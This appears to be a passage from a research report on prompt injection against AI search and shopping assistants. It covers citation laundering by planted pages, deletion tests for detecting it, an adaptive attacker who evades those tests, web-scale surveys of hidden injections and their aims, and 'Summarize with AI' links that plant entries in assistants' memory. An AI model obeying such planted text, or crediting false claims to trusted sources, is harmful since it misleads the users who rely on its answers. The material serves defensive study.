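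The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools in February 2025 and published the results in the Columbia Journalism Review as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Grok 3 did worst, answering 94% incorrectly, and 154 of its 200 citations led to error pages. The researchers ran each query once and acknowledge that few people use these tools this way.

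Both tests are more than a year old, and the products have changed since. The share of answers with a significant problem of any kind had already fallen from 51% to 37% between the BBC's first study and this one.

Ordinary errors like these make attacks hard to find. Suppose 15% of the kettle assistant's replies contain a bad citation by accident and one reply in 1,000 contains a laundered citation. An operator who checked 1,000 replies perfectly would find about 151 bad citations, of which one came from an attack.

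Watching the overall error rate doesn't help much either. If an attack raised it from 15% to 16%, the operator would need about 20,500 replies from before the attack and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If the rate rose from 1% to 2%, about 2,300 replies from each period would give the same chance. More accurate citations would also make attacks easier to notice.

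### Broken links and invented quotations

The easiest check is whether the cited page exists and contains the words the reply quotes. A program can request the page, strip its formatting and search for the quotation. This would have caught Grok's error pages and Perplexity's answer to a BBC question about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors. The EBU report shows three quotations in that answer. Two seem to be invented, and Perplexity had reworded the third.

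In the kettle assistant, the list of permitted page numbers already rules out nonexistent pages, and the summaries rarely quote anything. The developer could require the model to copy a supporting sentence for each claim into a separate field, and ordinary code could then check that the sentence appears on the cited page. Page 1 contains no sentence saying the Corvo was quietest, but the model might copy a real sentence that only says the magazine tested the Corvo, and the code would accept it.

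A genuine quotation can also be attributed to the wrong person. ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with a remark by Ukraine's economy minister, although the page it cited correctly attributed the remark to her. Honest citations can also fail the check, for instance when the page is behind a paywall or the assistant has translated the quotation.

### Why an entailment check rejects honest citations

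An entailment check compares meanings instead of words, usually with a language model as the judge. Researchers have used such checks on AI search for years. Guo names *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, by Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), as one of the sources of the standard version.

Guo tested a strict version on the reference model from the laundering experiments, using a separate language model as the judge. The table shows the results for replies that contained a citation.

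| Condition | Replies with a citation | Rejected | Laundered | Laundered and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 49 | 29 (59%) | 0 | – |
| Direct order | 47 | 31 (66%) | 13 | 12 |
| Main attack | 46 | 37 (80%) | 13 | 11 |

The check caught 23 of the 26 laundered replies. Guo still considers it unusable, because it rejected 59% of the citations when there was no attack (95% confidence interval about 45% to 72%). The direct order barely raised the number of rejections, so an operator who only counted them would not have noticed the attack.

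According to Guo, the errors were concentrated in sentences that only name a source, such as "This information comes from page 2." Such a sentence contains no fact to compare with the page, so a strict judge rejects it. Guo warns that skipping these sentences would create a loophole, because the attacker's article ends with a similar one. The operator could instead join each of these sentences to the claim it refers to. If a reply says that the Corvo was quietest and attributes this to page 1 in the next sentence, the program can have the judge check whether page 1 contains that claim. This might prevent many false alarms without creating the loophole.

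The 59% probably also overstates the false alarms, because it counts every citation in the unattacked replies as legitimate. The reference model answered only 46% of the questions correctly without an attack, so some of the 29 rejected citations may have deserved rejection. When a question requires facts from two documents, a judge that reads only one of them may also correctly reject it for not supporting the whole answer.

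Guo also objects that the check reads only the cited page, so it can't tell laundering from an honest mistake. This is true, but it matters little to the shopper, because in both cases page 1 doesn't support the claim and the app shouldn't link to it. It matters more to an operator deciding whether to remove page 4.

The check also accepts a citation to a page that supports the claim but played no part in the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the influence of cited documents on the text beside them as a critical, unverified assumption. Testing that assumption requires changing what the model reads.

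### Deleting a page to measure its influence

A deletion test removes one source and measures how much the answer changes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a simple version, in which a document's score for a claim is how much the claim's probability falls when that document is removed.

If the assistant picks the Corvo with probability 0.70 when it reads page 4 and 0.10 when it doesn't, page 4's score for that pick is the difference, 0.60.

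Guo compares the probabilities of all possible answers, not just one. Write $p(v)$ for the probability of answer $v$ when the model reads every page, and $p_{-i}(v)$ for its probability without page $i$. For an answer one token long, the influence of page $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{p_{-i}(v)}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if removing the page changes nothing. For longer answers, Guo adds it up over the tokens and leaves out the citation markers. If the reply cites page $b$, the causal citation gap is

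$$\text{CCG} = \max_i \Delta_i - \Delta_b$$

The gap is zero when the cited page had the most influence and positive when another page had more.

Suppose the kettle assistant picks the Corvo and cites page 1. Treating each brand name as one token, the operator removes each page in turn and gets these probabilities:

| Page removed | Arden | Brisk | Corvo | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | – |
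| 1 (magazine) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 2 (Arden's maker) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| 3 (Brisk's maker) | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 4 (Corvo's maker) | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.06 |
| 5 (buyers' reviews) | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.01 |

For page 4, the calculation is $0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.10} + 0.20\ln\frac{0.20}{0.75} + 0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.15} \approx 1.06$. The gap is $1.06 - 0.05 = 1.01$, so the citation to page 1 looks dishonest.

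Page 1's influence of 0.05 is misleading, however. Removing the magazine's test makes a Corvo pick more likely, so the test counted against the answer it is credited with supporting. The formula measures how far the probabilities move, but not in which direction.

Guo also uses a directed version for a known wrong answer, which measures how much removing a page lowers the log-probability of that answer. For the Corvo, this gives $\ln(0.70/0.10) \approx 1.95$ for page 4 and $\ln(0.70/0.80) \approx -0.13$ for page 1. An operator who doesn't know the right answer could still apply this version to whatever answer the assistant gave.

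### Thirteen laundered replies, or five

The main attack laundered 13 of the reference model's 100 replies, which Guo calls a nominal rate of 13%. The causal rate is 5%, because the attacker's page had the most influence in only 5 of those 13 replies. In 7 of the other 8, the cited source had the most influence.

Guo considers those 7 citations honest and treats the 5% as the main figure. Guo's explanation is that the attacker's article resembles ordinary reference prose and shares vocabulary with the trusted source, so the model actually uses both.

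The undirected formula is another possible explanation. The trusted source contained evidence for the correct answer, so removing it could make the model more confident of the wrong one, and the formula would count that as influence. Guo's other results are consistent with this explanation. When Guo applied the directed version to 20 successful direct orders, the attacker's page had the most influence in all 20. With the undirected version, which the definition of causal laundering uses, the page had the most influence in only 8 of the 13 replies that the direct order laundered. The two samples differ, so this comparison doesn't prove that the formula is the cause.

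Whatever the cause, "honest" is a strange word for those 7 citations, because each reply gave a wrong answer and credited it to a document that didn't support it. Someone who relied on the citations would have been misled 13 times.

### How well the deletion test works

Guo's detector flags any reply whose gap exceeds a threshold, set so that 95% of clean replies don't exceed it. For the reference model, the threshold was zero. After flagging a reply, the system deletes the most influential source and has the model answer again.

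| Attack | Laundered replies flagged | False-positive rate | Laundering before | Laundering after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 10 of 13 (77%) | 6% | 13% | 3% |
| Main attack, no instruction | 6 of 13 (46%) | 15% | 13% | 7% |

The detector seems better at catching direct orders, but with only 13 cases of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance. In the main attack, it missed the 7 cases in which the cited source had the most influence, because a threshold of zero can't flag those.

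Deleting the source restored the correct answer in about 40% of the flagged cases. On questions without an attack, the model's accuracy stayed at 46%, so the false alarms did little damage to the answers.

With $k$ sources, the test takes $k + 1$ runs of the model, or six for the kettle assistant's five pages. Guo also tried a version that ranks the sources by how many words they share with the answer, which sometimes lets it skip one of the four runs. On the direct order, this version flagged 46% of laundered replies, compared with 77% for the full test, and had a false-positive rate of 2%. Like PromptKeeper, both versions need token probabilities. If a commercial model doesn't provide them, an operator could estimate them for a short field such as "pick" by running the model many times with and without each page, but this would cost far more.

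The thresholds did not carry over to models that cite heavily. In 95% of clean replies, the gap was up to 101.8 for Qwen3-4B and up to 14.7 for Phi-4-mini. Thresholds that high caught no laundering. With a threshold of zero, the detector wrongly flagged 28% to 45% of replies.

Answer length could explain part of the difference in scale, because Guo adds up the influence over every token and longer answers have more tokens. But length can't explain why so many clean replies had a gap above zero. Even without an attack, these models often cite a source other than the most influential one, perhaps because they can answer without the sources. Guo concludes that the defence is most effective in the cases that have the least need for it.

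Some of those citations may be accurate, though. The normal kettle reply cites page 1 for the noise test and pages 1 and 5 for the leaking lid. Only one page can have the most influence on the whole reply, so a test of the whole reply may flag an accurate citation to the other page. Splitting the reply into separate claims and testing each one would be fairer, but it would take more runs.

### An attacker who knows about the test

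Guo also tested an attacker who tries to make the trusted source look influential. In this version, the planted article quotes a little of the trusted source, so that the model's answer depends on both.

The reference model gave the wrong answer in 59% of replies, down from 68%, but it cited the trusted source in 40%, up from 25%. Laundering rose from 13% to 21%. The laundering that remained after the second attempt rose from 7% to 12% because the attacker laundered more replies. The detector flagged 43% of the laundered replies, about the same share as before.

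The causal rate was 5% for both the original attack and the adapted one, even though the adapted attack led 8 more replies in every 100 to credit a false answer to a trusted document. An operator who tracked only the causal rate would conclude that the new attack was no worse.

An attacker could also weaken the check for quoted words by putting a genuine sentence from the trusted magazine in the planted page. The model could then copy that sentence as its evidence. An entailment check should still reject the citation, provided that the judge assesses whether the sentence supports the claim and doesn't just confirm that it exists.

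### When several pages make the same claim

Deleting one page at a time works badly if another page can produce the same answer. Suppose Corvo's maker also posts a fake review on page 5 with the same false claim. If the operator removes only page 4 or only page 5, the assistant's answer stays the same, so neither page seems to have any influence. The same problem affects honest pages. The magazine and the buyers both report the leaking lid, so removing either one may change nothing.

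In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested methods for tracing a wrong answer to the passages that caused it. They planted an instruction five times in documents of more than 10,000 words, or added five false texts to a large collection from which the model received 50 texts per question. Each method then picked the five passages it rated most responsible. Removing one passage at a time found only 13% to 34% of the planted passages, while TracLLM, their own system, found 77% to 89%.

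TracLLM divides the passages into a few groups. It adds each group to different combinations of the other groups and measures how much more probable the answer becomes. It keeps the five groups with the highest scores, splits each in half and repeats the process until each group holds one passage. Because it tests groups in combination, it can find two texts that work only together. In one test of such pairs, it found 95% of the planted passages.

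This took between 96 and 645 seconds per answer on a server with four high-end graphics processors. That is too slow for shoppers waiting for product advice, and Wang and colleagues recommend the system for investigations after an attack.

A much faster method in the same tests gave the model each passage alone and measured how probable the wrong answer became. It took 2 to 5 seconds and found 76% to 87% of the planted passages, nearly as many as TracLLM, but only 14% in the test of pairs. It would also work poorly for the kettle shop, because a model that reads only the Corvo's product page will probably recommend the Corvo even if the page is honest.

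A model's own list of the passages it used is poor evidence in an investigation, because planted text can influence that list too. Asking GPT-4o for such a list identified 78% to 88% of the false texts, but only 37% to 55% when those texts also included an instruction not to cite them.

### Who can run each check

A reader can open the link and search the page for the claim. In the kettle shop example, she would search the magazine's test for "Corvo", which takes less than a minute and is enough to expose laundering. She can't remove a page and rerun the assistant, but she has little reason to. If the claim that the Corvo was quietest isn't on page 1, she should ignore it, whether or not anyone planted it.

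An operator can have code check every link and quotation, and can run an entailment check on most replies. When a citation fails, the app should remove it or have the model try again, because blocking every such reply would block many good ones. The deletion test makes more sense for replies that have already failed a check, or for expensive purchases. If one reply in 1,000 is laundered, a detector with a 77% catch rate and a 6% false-positive rate raises roughly 80 false alarms for each attack it finds. That may be tolerable if an alarm only makes the model try again, but not if someone has to investigate each one.

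An investigator starts with a reply known to be wrong and can spend ten minutes of computing time on it. TracLLM suits this work, but it lists five passages even when only one is planted, so a person still has to read them. It also does not use the citation in the reply, so the investigator has to compare that with the list by hand. This only works if the operator saved the pages exactly as the model received them, in the same order, because Corvo's maker can edit page 4 as soon as the complaints begin.

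## What injections on the public web try to achieve, and how often they work

Corvo's maker is fictional, and researchers played the attacker in most of the experiments so far. Khodayari and colleagues searched a public archive of the web to find out what instructions people plant on real websites. Few of the site owners they found were trying to sell anything. Many wanted AI companies to leave their pages alone, and most put their instructions where a text-only application might never read them.

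### The search

The researchers used the October 2025 snapshot of the Common Crawl archive, which covers 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They searched for wordings known from earlier injections and checked the matches, which left 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. They then added pages found through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan servers across the internet, for a total of 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The added pages made the collection more varied, but they can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because the researchers used the scanners specifically to find more injections.

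In 78.4% of cases, the injection was in the website's own content. Another 20.1% were in content hosted on third-party platforms, and only 1.4% came from visitors. Corvo's maker, who plants text on its own product page, is therefore more typical than someone who hides an instruction in a buyer's review. But Common Crawl contains little social media and no pages behind a login, and visitors write most of the text in both.

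### What the planted text asks for

Two researchers sorted the injections by aim. The table leaves out a few rare aims, such as making a model run commands. Its rows overlap because one injection can have several aims.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Injections per host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage output | 8,469 | 1,840 | 4.6 |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | 2.3 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | 12.6 |
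| Override with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 | 21.8 |
| Product or content promotion | 1,040 | 35 | 29.7 |
| Forced citation | 542 | 2 | 271 |
| Forced positive review | 502 | 85 | 5.9 |
| Links to boost a site's search ranking | 346 | 10 | 34.6 |
| Promotion of a job candidate | 48 | 23 | 2.1 |
| Request for the system prompt | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |

Garbage output includes random strings, endless repetition and general nonsense. One page contains an instruction to output the word "cabbage" five million times. Khodayari and colleagues classify such requests as offensive, but judging by their own counts, many of the people who wrote them were probably defending something. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,840 have garbage requests and 1,795 have data-protection prompts, so at least 1,593 must have both (1,840 + 1,795 − 2,042). One website owner instructs models to return random numbers, then claims that anyone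 who trains a model on the site's content gives up their own intellectual property. The owner is presumably annoyed with AI companies and not trying to influence what shoppers read.

The bot-detection prompts are defensive too. Most are instructions for an AI system to include a particular phrase in what it writes, such as a job application, forum post or sign-up form, so that the site can recognise it. ICML used the same method on its reviewers.

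A site owner may write a prompt to annoy companies that collect training data, but a person's summariser can read the same page. If the model obeys the prompt, the person gets random numbers. Defensive prompts can therefore break an application's output just as an attack would.

The self-promotion attempts are closer to the kettle example. One page calls itself the authoritative source on its subject, tells models to trust no other source and asks for citations and exposure. An Excel tutorial asks for a positive review. A job candidate's page tells the model to give that candidate a perfect score in every category and take points off everyone else. The five kinds of self-promotion in the table add up to 2,478, but the researchers count only 1,521 separate injections, so many of them ask for several things at once. The first page, for example, probably counts as both a forced citation and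 a promotion.

### Counting injections and counting hosts

Forced citations account for slightly more injections than forced positive reviews (542 versus 502), but they appear on only two hosts, compared with 85 for forced reviews. One or two site owners copied a demand for citations onto 541 pages, while dozens of others each asked for good reviews on a few pages.

The number of pages is better for estimating how often an application will come across an injection, since applications read pages one at a time. The number of hosts is closer to the number of people who have tried an injection. By that measure, product promotion is rare, with 35 hosts in the whole collection.

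The number of hosts can also be a misleading measure of how many people added injections. One type of injection, in a field named X-LLM that servers send with a page, appears 1,022 times on 1,017 hosts, half of all the hosts in the study. A thousand site owners may each have added it, but one hosting company or one popular piece of software could have added it to all of their sites.

The wording is just as repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues grouped near-identical prompts into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of the injections. The most common one appears 3,504 times. The researchers suggest that defenders start with these templates, which makes sense for the injections they found but wouldn't help much against one with new wording.

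Khodayari and colleagues probably undercount subtle injections, because they searched for known injection phrases, many of which tell a model to ignore its instructions. They found that 99% of the injections try to replace the model's task, and they conclude that site owners rarely use subtle persuasion, but their search was bound to find mostly blunt injections. Nestaas and colleagues showed that it is sometimes enough to address the model and praise the product. A search for known phrases could easily miss a page that does this, along with injections in other languages or in images, which is why Khodayari and colleagues call their counts a lower bound. The undercount is probably larger for injections that promote a product than for those that make the model write garbage, since sellers have good reason to be subtle.

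The injections are also rarer on popular sites, with a low rate among the 10,000 most visited domains and a sharp rise beyond the first 100,000. Shopping and job-listing sites have higher rates than most, even among fairly popular domains. Search engines normally rank popular sites first, so a shopping assistant that reads only the top five results should encounter fewer injections than the raw counts suggest, although the higher rate on shopping sites makes this reduction smaller.

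### Where the text sits

When a browser requests a page, the server first sends fields called HTTP headers, which give details such as the file type and how long the browser may store the file. Site owners can add their own headers, and many have added one addressed to AI systems. Others put instructions in structured data, the machine-readable facts that shops supply to search engines, or in comments that programmers leave in a page's code.

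| Place | Injections | Hosts | Does a browser display it on the page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 1,648 | No |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 76 | No |
| Comments in the code | 675 | 48 | No |
| Page metadata | 221 | 68 | No |
| Ordinary page elements | 4,608 | 330 | Yes, unless the site hides it |

The first four rows make up 70% of the injections. A visitor won't see any of this text, and a text-only application may not receive it either. In a small test described in *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) built a fake council page about bin collections and planted six instructions on it in different ways. The text extractor dropped two, one in a comment and one in an image description. It kept the other four, including white text on a white background and a block that the page's styling stopped browsers from displaying. Extractors of this kind keep the words between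 a page's tags and ignore the styling that would hide them.

An application that strips pages this way, as the kettle assistant does, would miss the headers, comments and most of the metadata. It would read at most 30% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, or 43% if its extractor keeps structured data. An application that passes the whole server response to the model could read nearly all of them.

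In January 2026, the researchers used a browser to load the pages where they had found 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements. Only 236 were visible and 2,703 were hidden, mostly through low contrast, overlapping elements, tiny type or a position outside the visible part of the window. Nearly all the rest were no longer on their pages.

The definition of "hidden" is broad, though, and includes any text whose contrast with the background is below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines recommend for normal text. Mid-grey letters on white fall just short of that minimum, but most people can read them. The definition also includes text outside the visible part of the window, which a visitor may only need to scroll to see. Some of the injections counted as hidden may therefore be ordinary grey text at the bottom of a page.

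This could partly explain why other researchers found much more visible text. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 that 37.8% of the injections in its data were visible. Two of its examples are in page footers, where few people look, and one of these promotes a site that impersonates a betting company. Unit 42 also collects its data from what its security products come across, so its results needn't match those from the other sample.

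Hiding the text helps Corvo's maker because customers would find it strange to see an instruction addressed to a machine. But hiding it also makes it easier to detect, as with the hidden requests in scientific papers.

### How long injections stay online

Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages where they had found injections in October 2025. Injections were already present in 65.8% of the copies from a year earlier. They conclude that injections are highly durable.

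Looking backwards can exaggerate how long injections last, because it starts from those that had survived until October and leaves out those that owners removed earlier. In the browser test, 34% of the injections in ordinary page elements had disappeared by January, about three months after the snapshot. Some had been in job adverts or product listings that no longer existed, and a few sites may have shown the test browser a different page. Many injections last for years, probably including most of those in headers, but those in a page's own text seem to be added and removed with the text around them.

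### How often models obey

To test whether these injections work, the researchers removed duplicate prompts and drew 100 at random, each with one page that contained it. They had 13 models summarise every page in four formats, 5,200 runs in total, and read each reply to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction.

The plain-text format contained only the page's words. The HTML format kept the code, including tags and comments. The raw response added the HTTP headers, and the snapshot described the page as a browser displayed it. The table's last column excludes runs that ended in an error.

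| Format | Complied | Ended in an error | Complied, if no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Stripping a page's HTML tags removes the evidence that its owner hid the instruction from people. Suppose that page 4 contains a sentence for AI systems inside a tag that sets the text size to zero. A model that receives the HTML may infer from the tag that the sentence isn't part of the product description. In plain text, the sentence appears between the Corvo's capacity and its guarantee and looks like any other.

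The errors complicate this explanation. Most occurred because the page was longer than the model's context window, the most text it can take in. A model that fails to produce a summary can't obey an injection either, so the failure looks like resistance. A developer who saw only the first column might decide to feed raw responses to a small model, which would then fail to produce a quarter of the summaries.

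But the errors probably don't account for the whole difference. There were 1,300 runs in each format, so models complied about 51 times with plain text and 14 times with HTML. To match the plain-text count, another 37 of the roughly 264 failed HTML runs, or 14%, would have had to end in compliance. Even the group of models that complied most often did so only 8% of the time on plain text. The snapshots also had a low compliance rate, even though they had few errors.

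The snapshot results are also hard to interpret, but for a different reason. A snapshot may leave out text that the browser doesn't display, in which case the model never receives the injection. It's hard to say how much of the low rate comes from models recognising hidden text and how much from not receiving it. Either way, a developer would be better off with snapshots than with stripped text.

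The smallest models also complied most often. The three with up to 8 billion parameters complied in 8.0% of plain-text runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups, and produced 50 of the 81 successful injections in the experiment. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, produced five successful injections in 800 runs. Companies often use small models to summarise pages in bulk because they are cheap, so the models most likely to follow injected instructions may also process the most pages.

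### What 3.9% can and can't tell us

The 3.9% is an average over 100 prompts, and Khodayari and colleagues don't report how many of those prompts remained after the pages were stripped to plain text. Any prompts in headers or comments would have been removed, and runs without a prompt could only count as failures. If half of the 100 survived, models complied in nearly 8% of the runs that included the prompt. The plain-text rate therefore measures how often injections worked on the page as a whole, and may understate how often models follow the prompts they receive.

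The sample also gives every distinct wording equal weight, so a prompt that appears once counts as much as one that appears thousands of times. This is a reasonable way to compare formats, but it means 3.9% isn't the share of injected pages on the web that would affect a summary.

The most important gap for this report is that the paper breaks down its results by model, in an appendix, but not by what the prompt asked for. The study therefore doesn't show whether requests for promotion work more or less often than other requests.

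A model may recognise a request for nonsense more easily than a request for praise, because nonsense conflicts much more with the user's request for a summary. Praise is also harder to score. A summary of an advert will usually sound like an advert, and the researchers had no summaries of the same pages without the injections for comparison. They could easily tell when a model had switched to German, but may have missed a slightly more favourable description of a spreadsheet tutorial. The test is also weak evidence about recommendations, because a model summarising one page has no competitors to rank lower. The controlled product experiments are better evidence for that.

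An application that reads pages at random would meet a successful injection roughly once in 3.2 million pages, since about eight pages in a million contain an injection and 3.9% of those would succeed on stripped text. At five pages per question, that is about one in 640,000 questions. This rough estimate leaves out injections that the search missed and is too low for topics such as shopping. It may be too high for applications that mainly read popular sites. Still, most people who use a search assistant probably won't often meet an obvious injection that works. A kettle maker would try to get a doctored page in front of people whose queries lead straight to it, and their risk is much higher.

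### Are attempts becoming more common?

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) describes another search of Common Crawl. Google's researchers looked for known injection phrases and had Gemini judge the purpose of each match and whether it seemed out of place. People then reviewed the results. Many of the first matches were harmless, because security articles and research papers quote injections to explain them.

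The rest were mostly pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away, search optimisation, and instructions that would help a reader, such as a request to add relevant context to a summary. One site tried to send AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. An automated marketing tool seemed to have written one of the promotional prompts. Google found few attempts to steal data, including at least one site owner's experiment, and describes the attempts overall as unsophisticated.

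Google's most quoted figure is a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise is hard to interpret. A rise from 25 to 33 cases could easily be chance. A rise from 2,500 to 3,300 almost certainly isn't, but one site owner who copied an instruction onto several hundred pages could still have caused it. Google uses "malicious" to mean theft of data or destruction of files. It puts promotion in a separate category and doesn't say whether promotion increased.

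Unit 42's data contain a higher share of serious attempts. Irrelevant output was still the most common aim, at 28.6%, but 14.2% of the injections tried to destroy data and 9.5% tried to get past AI content moderation. One page advertised "military glasses" with fake comments and a fake discount, and contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. These attempts are a commercial version of the planted requests for good peer reviews, and their target may also be a text-only application, one that returns only a verdict. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this worked on a real advertising reviewer.

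Much of the later reporting concerns agents. In April 2026, Forcepoint described ten injections aimed at committing fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani considers a browser assistant that can only summarise to be low-risk. That's fair compared with an agent that can make payments, but four months later Forcepoint published Gibney's test with the false invoice, in which a summary alone could have cost someone money. In July, Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found hidden text on websites meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

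Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* points out that neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools, but people could also have copied the templates from each other. The cabbage prompt appears in both Unit 42's data and Khodayari and colleagues' data, and people may well have passed it around as a joke.

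A newer scan covers only HTTP headers. IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* reports that Signals Corps examined 217 million responses in a Common Crawl snapshot from 2026 and found that nearly 8,000 sites send headers addressed to AI systems. One header contains an instruction to reply with a particular number, and another contains an instruction to reply with the word "meow". The total doesn't show growth from the 1,648 hosts that the earlier study found with injections in their headers, because Signals Corps counted every header addressed to AI, and only some of these were attempts to manipulate a model.

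Researchers from the security company Radware and the Technion in Israel found 2,281 passages on the code-sharing site GitHub that addressed AI systems and were hidden from people reading the page, according to HeadTopics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査*. Of these, 67% were notes that development teams had written for their own AI agents. Only 43, or 2%, were attacks on someone else's agent, and 44% of those attacks tried to steal passwords or keys.

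The researchers tried the 43 attacks on five models. Four never complied, and the fifth, a small and fast model named GPT-5.6 Luna, complied with eight (19%, 95% confidence interval about 10% to 33%). These attacks targeted agents, so the rate doesn't carry over to a summariser, but the small model was again the most vulnerable.

These scans show that people are trying to inject instructions through web pages, and the laboratory runs show that some of the attempts would work on some models. None of the scans measured whether a planted instruction changed what a real person saw. The reviews that ICML caught are still better evidence of an effect in ordinary use.

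### "Summarize with AI" links

The 31 companies that Microsoft reported in February 2026 used a method that doesn't require an assistant to find their page at all. They put the instruction in a link and waited for someone to click it. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning. It works as follows:

1. A company puts a button labelled "Summarize with AI" on its website, or a similar link in an email. The link leads to the real website of an AI assistant, and the rest of the address contains a prompt that the company has written.
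2. The user clicks the button, and the assistant opens in their own browser.
3. The assistant's website reads the prompt from the address and puts it in the box where the user would normally type. In the cases that Microsoft describes, it then runs automatically.
4. The model receives a message that appears to come from the user. It asks for a summary of the company's page, and also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
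5. The model writes the summary, as the user expected. If the assistant has a memory and accepts the second request, it saves an entry about the company.
6. In later conversations, the assistant's software adds saved entries to the model's input, and the model treats them as the user's own preferences.

This indirect injection arrives in the user's own message, as it does when a visitor pastes text that a website has altered. Training a model to trust its user more than a web page therefore helps the company. The request is also plausible, since people have good reasons to ask an assistant to remember things. Only the user could know that she didn't write the sentence, and she may not have looked at the box before the summary appeared.

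Microsoft found the links by examining 60 days of web addresses in email traffic. They contained 50 distinct prompts from companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. Every company was a real business, and one sold security products. Most of the prompts that Microsoft quotes are instructions to remember a site as a source for future citations or as an authority on its subject, but the most aggressive ones put whole paragraphs of advertising into the assistant's memory. Free tools and website plugins generate such links, so a company needs no technical skill to create them.

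A search for phrases that cancel earlier instructions would miss most of these prompts, because they are polite requests for something extra that leave those instructions in place. This is another reason to think the 35 hosts in the earlier table understate how many companies are trying to promote themselves. That count isn't comparable with Microsoft's 31 companies, which are only the ones that turned up in the email links it examined.

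Microsoft demonstrated with a made-up website that an assistant can save the entry. The companies' intentions are well documented, but Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked a real link, how many assistants saved anything, or whether their later recommendations changed. It says that the effect varies between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

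### What a saved entry can do

*MEMORY Wins All* (2026) examines how bias can be planted in AI systems' memories through social media. It explains that software gives the model stored memories as trusted context, so a planted entry affects every later request that recalls it. It also describes DrunkAgent, an earlier attack on a system in which each product has its own AI agent with a memory. The attacker adds an instruction to a product's description, the agent saves the promotional text, and the system keeps promoting the product.

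A planted memory affects only the later requests that recall it. An assistant with hundreds of saved memories may add only a few of them to each conversation, so a planted entry has to compete with the others, much as a web page has to get past a retriever. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a set of tests for agents with memory, tested this by filling several memory systems with harmless conversations and then planting entries. The planted entries still worked, but in every system their effects were weaker than when the memory started out empty. In three of the systems, poisoning also made it harder to recall the harmless conversations. The tests did not cover the assistants in Microsoft's report, but the competition should be similar wherever software selects which memories to use. A planted entry may therefore have more influence on someone who has just started using an assistant than on someone who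 has used it for years.

Most assistants have a page where users can look for such entries among their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Users can also hover over the button to read the address before clicking. Microsoft recommends that organisations search emails and chat messages for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This works well for the prompts in its report, but a company could avoid those words, and a colleague who shares a useful prompt might be flagged by mistake.

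The tests for product promotion also have to include the assistant's memory. Suppose the shopper once clicked a button on the Corvo's website, and the kettle assistant saved a note that the Corvo is the best brand. If it now picks the Corvo, the operator can delete each of the five pages in turn and find that none is responsible. To check the memory, the operator has to run the same request with and without the shopper's saved entries.

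## Detectors and defences that work across all the failures

Most of the checks so far each address one kind of failure. Paired runs reveal a changed pick, a canary string reveals a leaked system prompt, a schema rules out a malformed reply, and a deletion test can expose a false citation. But the kettle shop doesn't know what the owners of its five pages want. For a defence that doesn't depend on the attacker's aim, it could screen every page for instructions before the model reads it, or choose a model that is less likely to follow instructions in a page.

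### Known phrases and hidden text

The simplest detector searches a page's text for known injection phrases and returns any matches. It is fast enough for very large collections. Khodayari and colleagues used it for their web search, with a list of 3,963 phrases, because they judged that trained detectors and perplexity filters would need too much computing power.

Their search matched 20,350 pages in Common Crawl, and they confirmed injections on 9,676 of them. The other 10,700 or so were harmless pages such as tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. The false-positive rate was tiny, at about nine pages per million, but more than half of the flagged pages were harmless because real injections are about as rare as false positives.

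Phrase matching misses new wordings, other languages and encoded text. *AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) tested a keyword list on 250 attack prompts in ten categories. The list missed between 24% and 84% of the prompts in each category, including 36% of the direct orders to ignore earlier instructions, which such lists are meant to catch. These figures are rough because the filters were simulations and each category had only 25 prompts, which gives the 36% a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 55%. Oddly, the strictest filter let through slightly more encoded attacks than the next strictest (76% compared with 72%), even though it used the same checks plus others.

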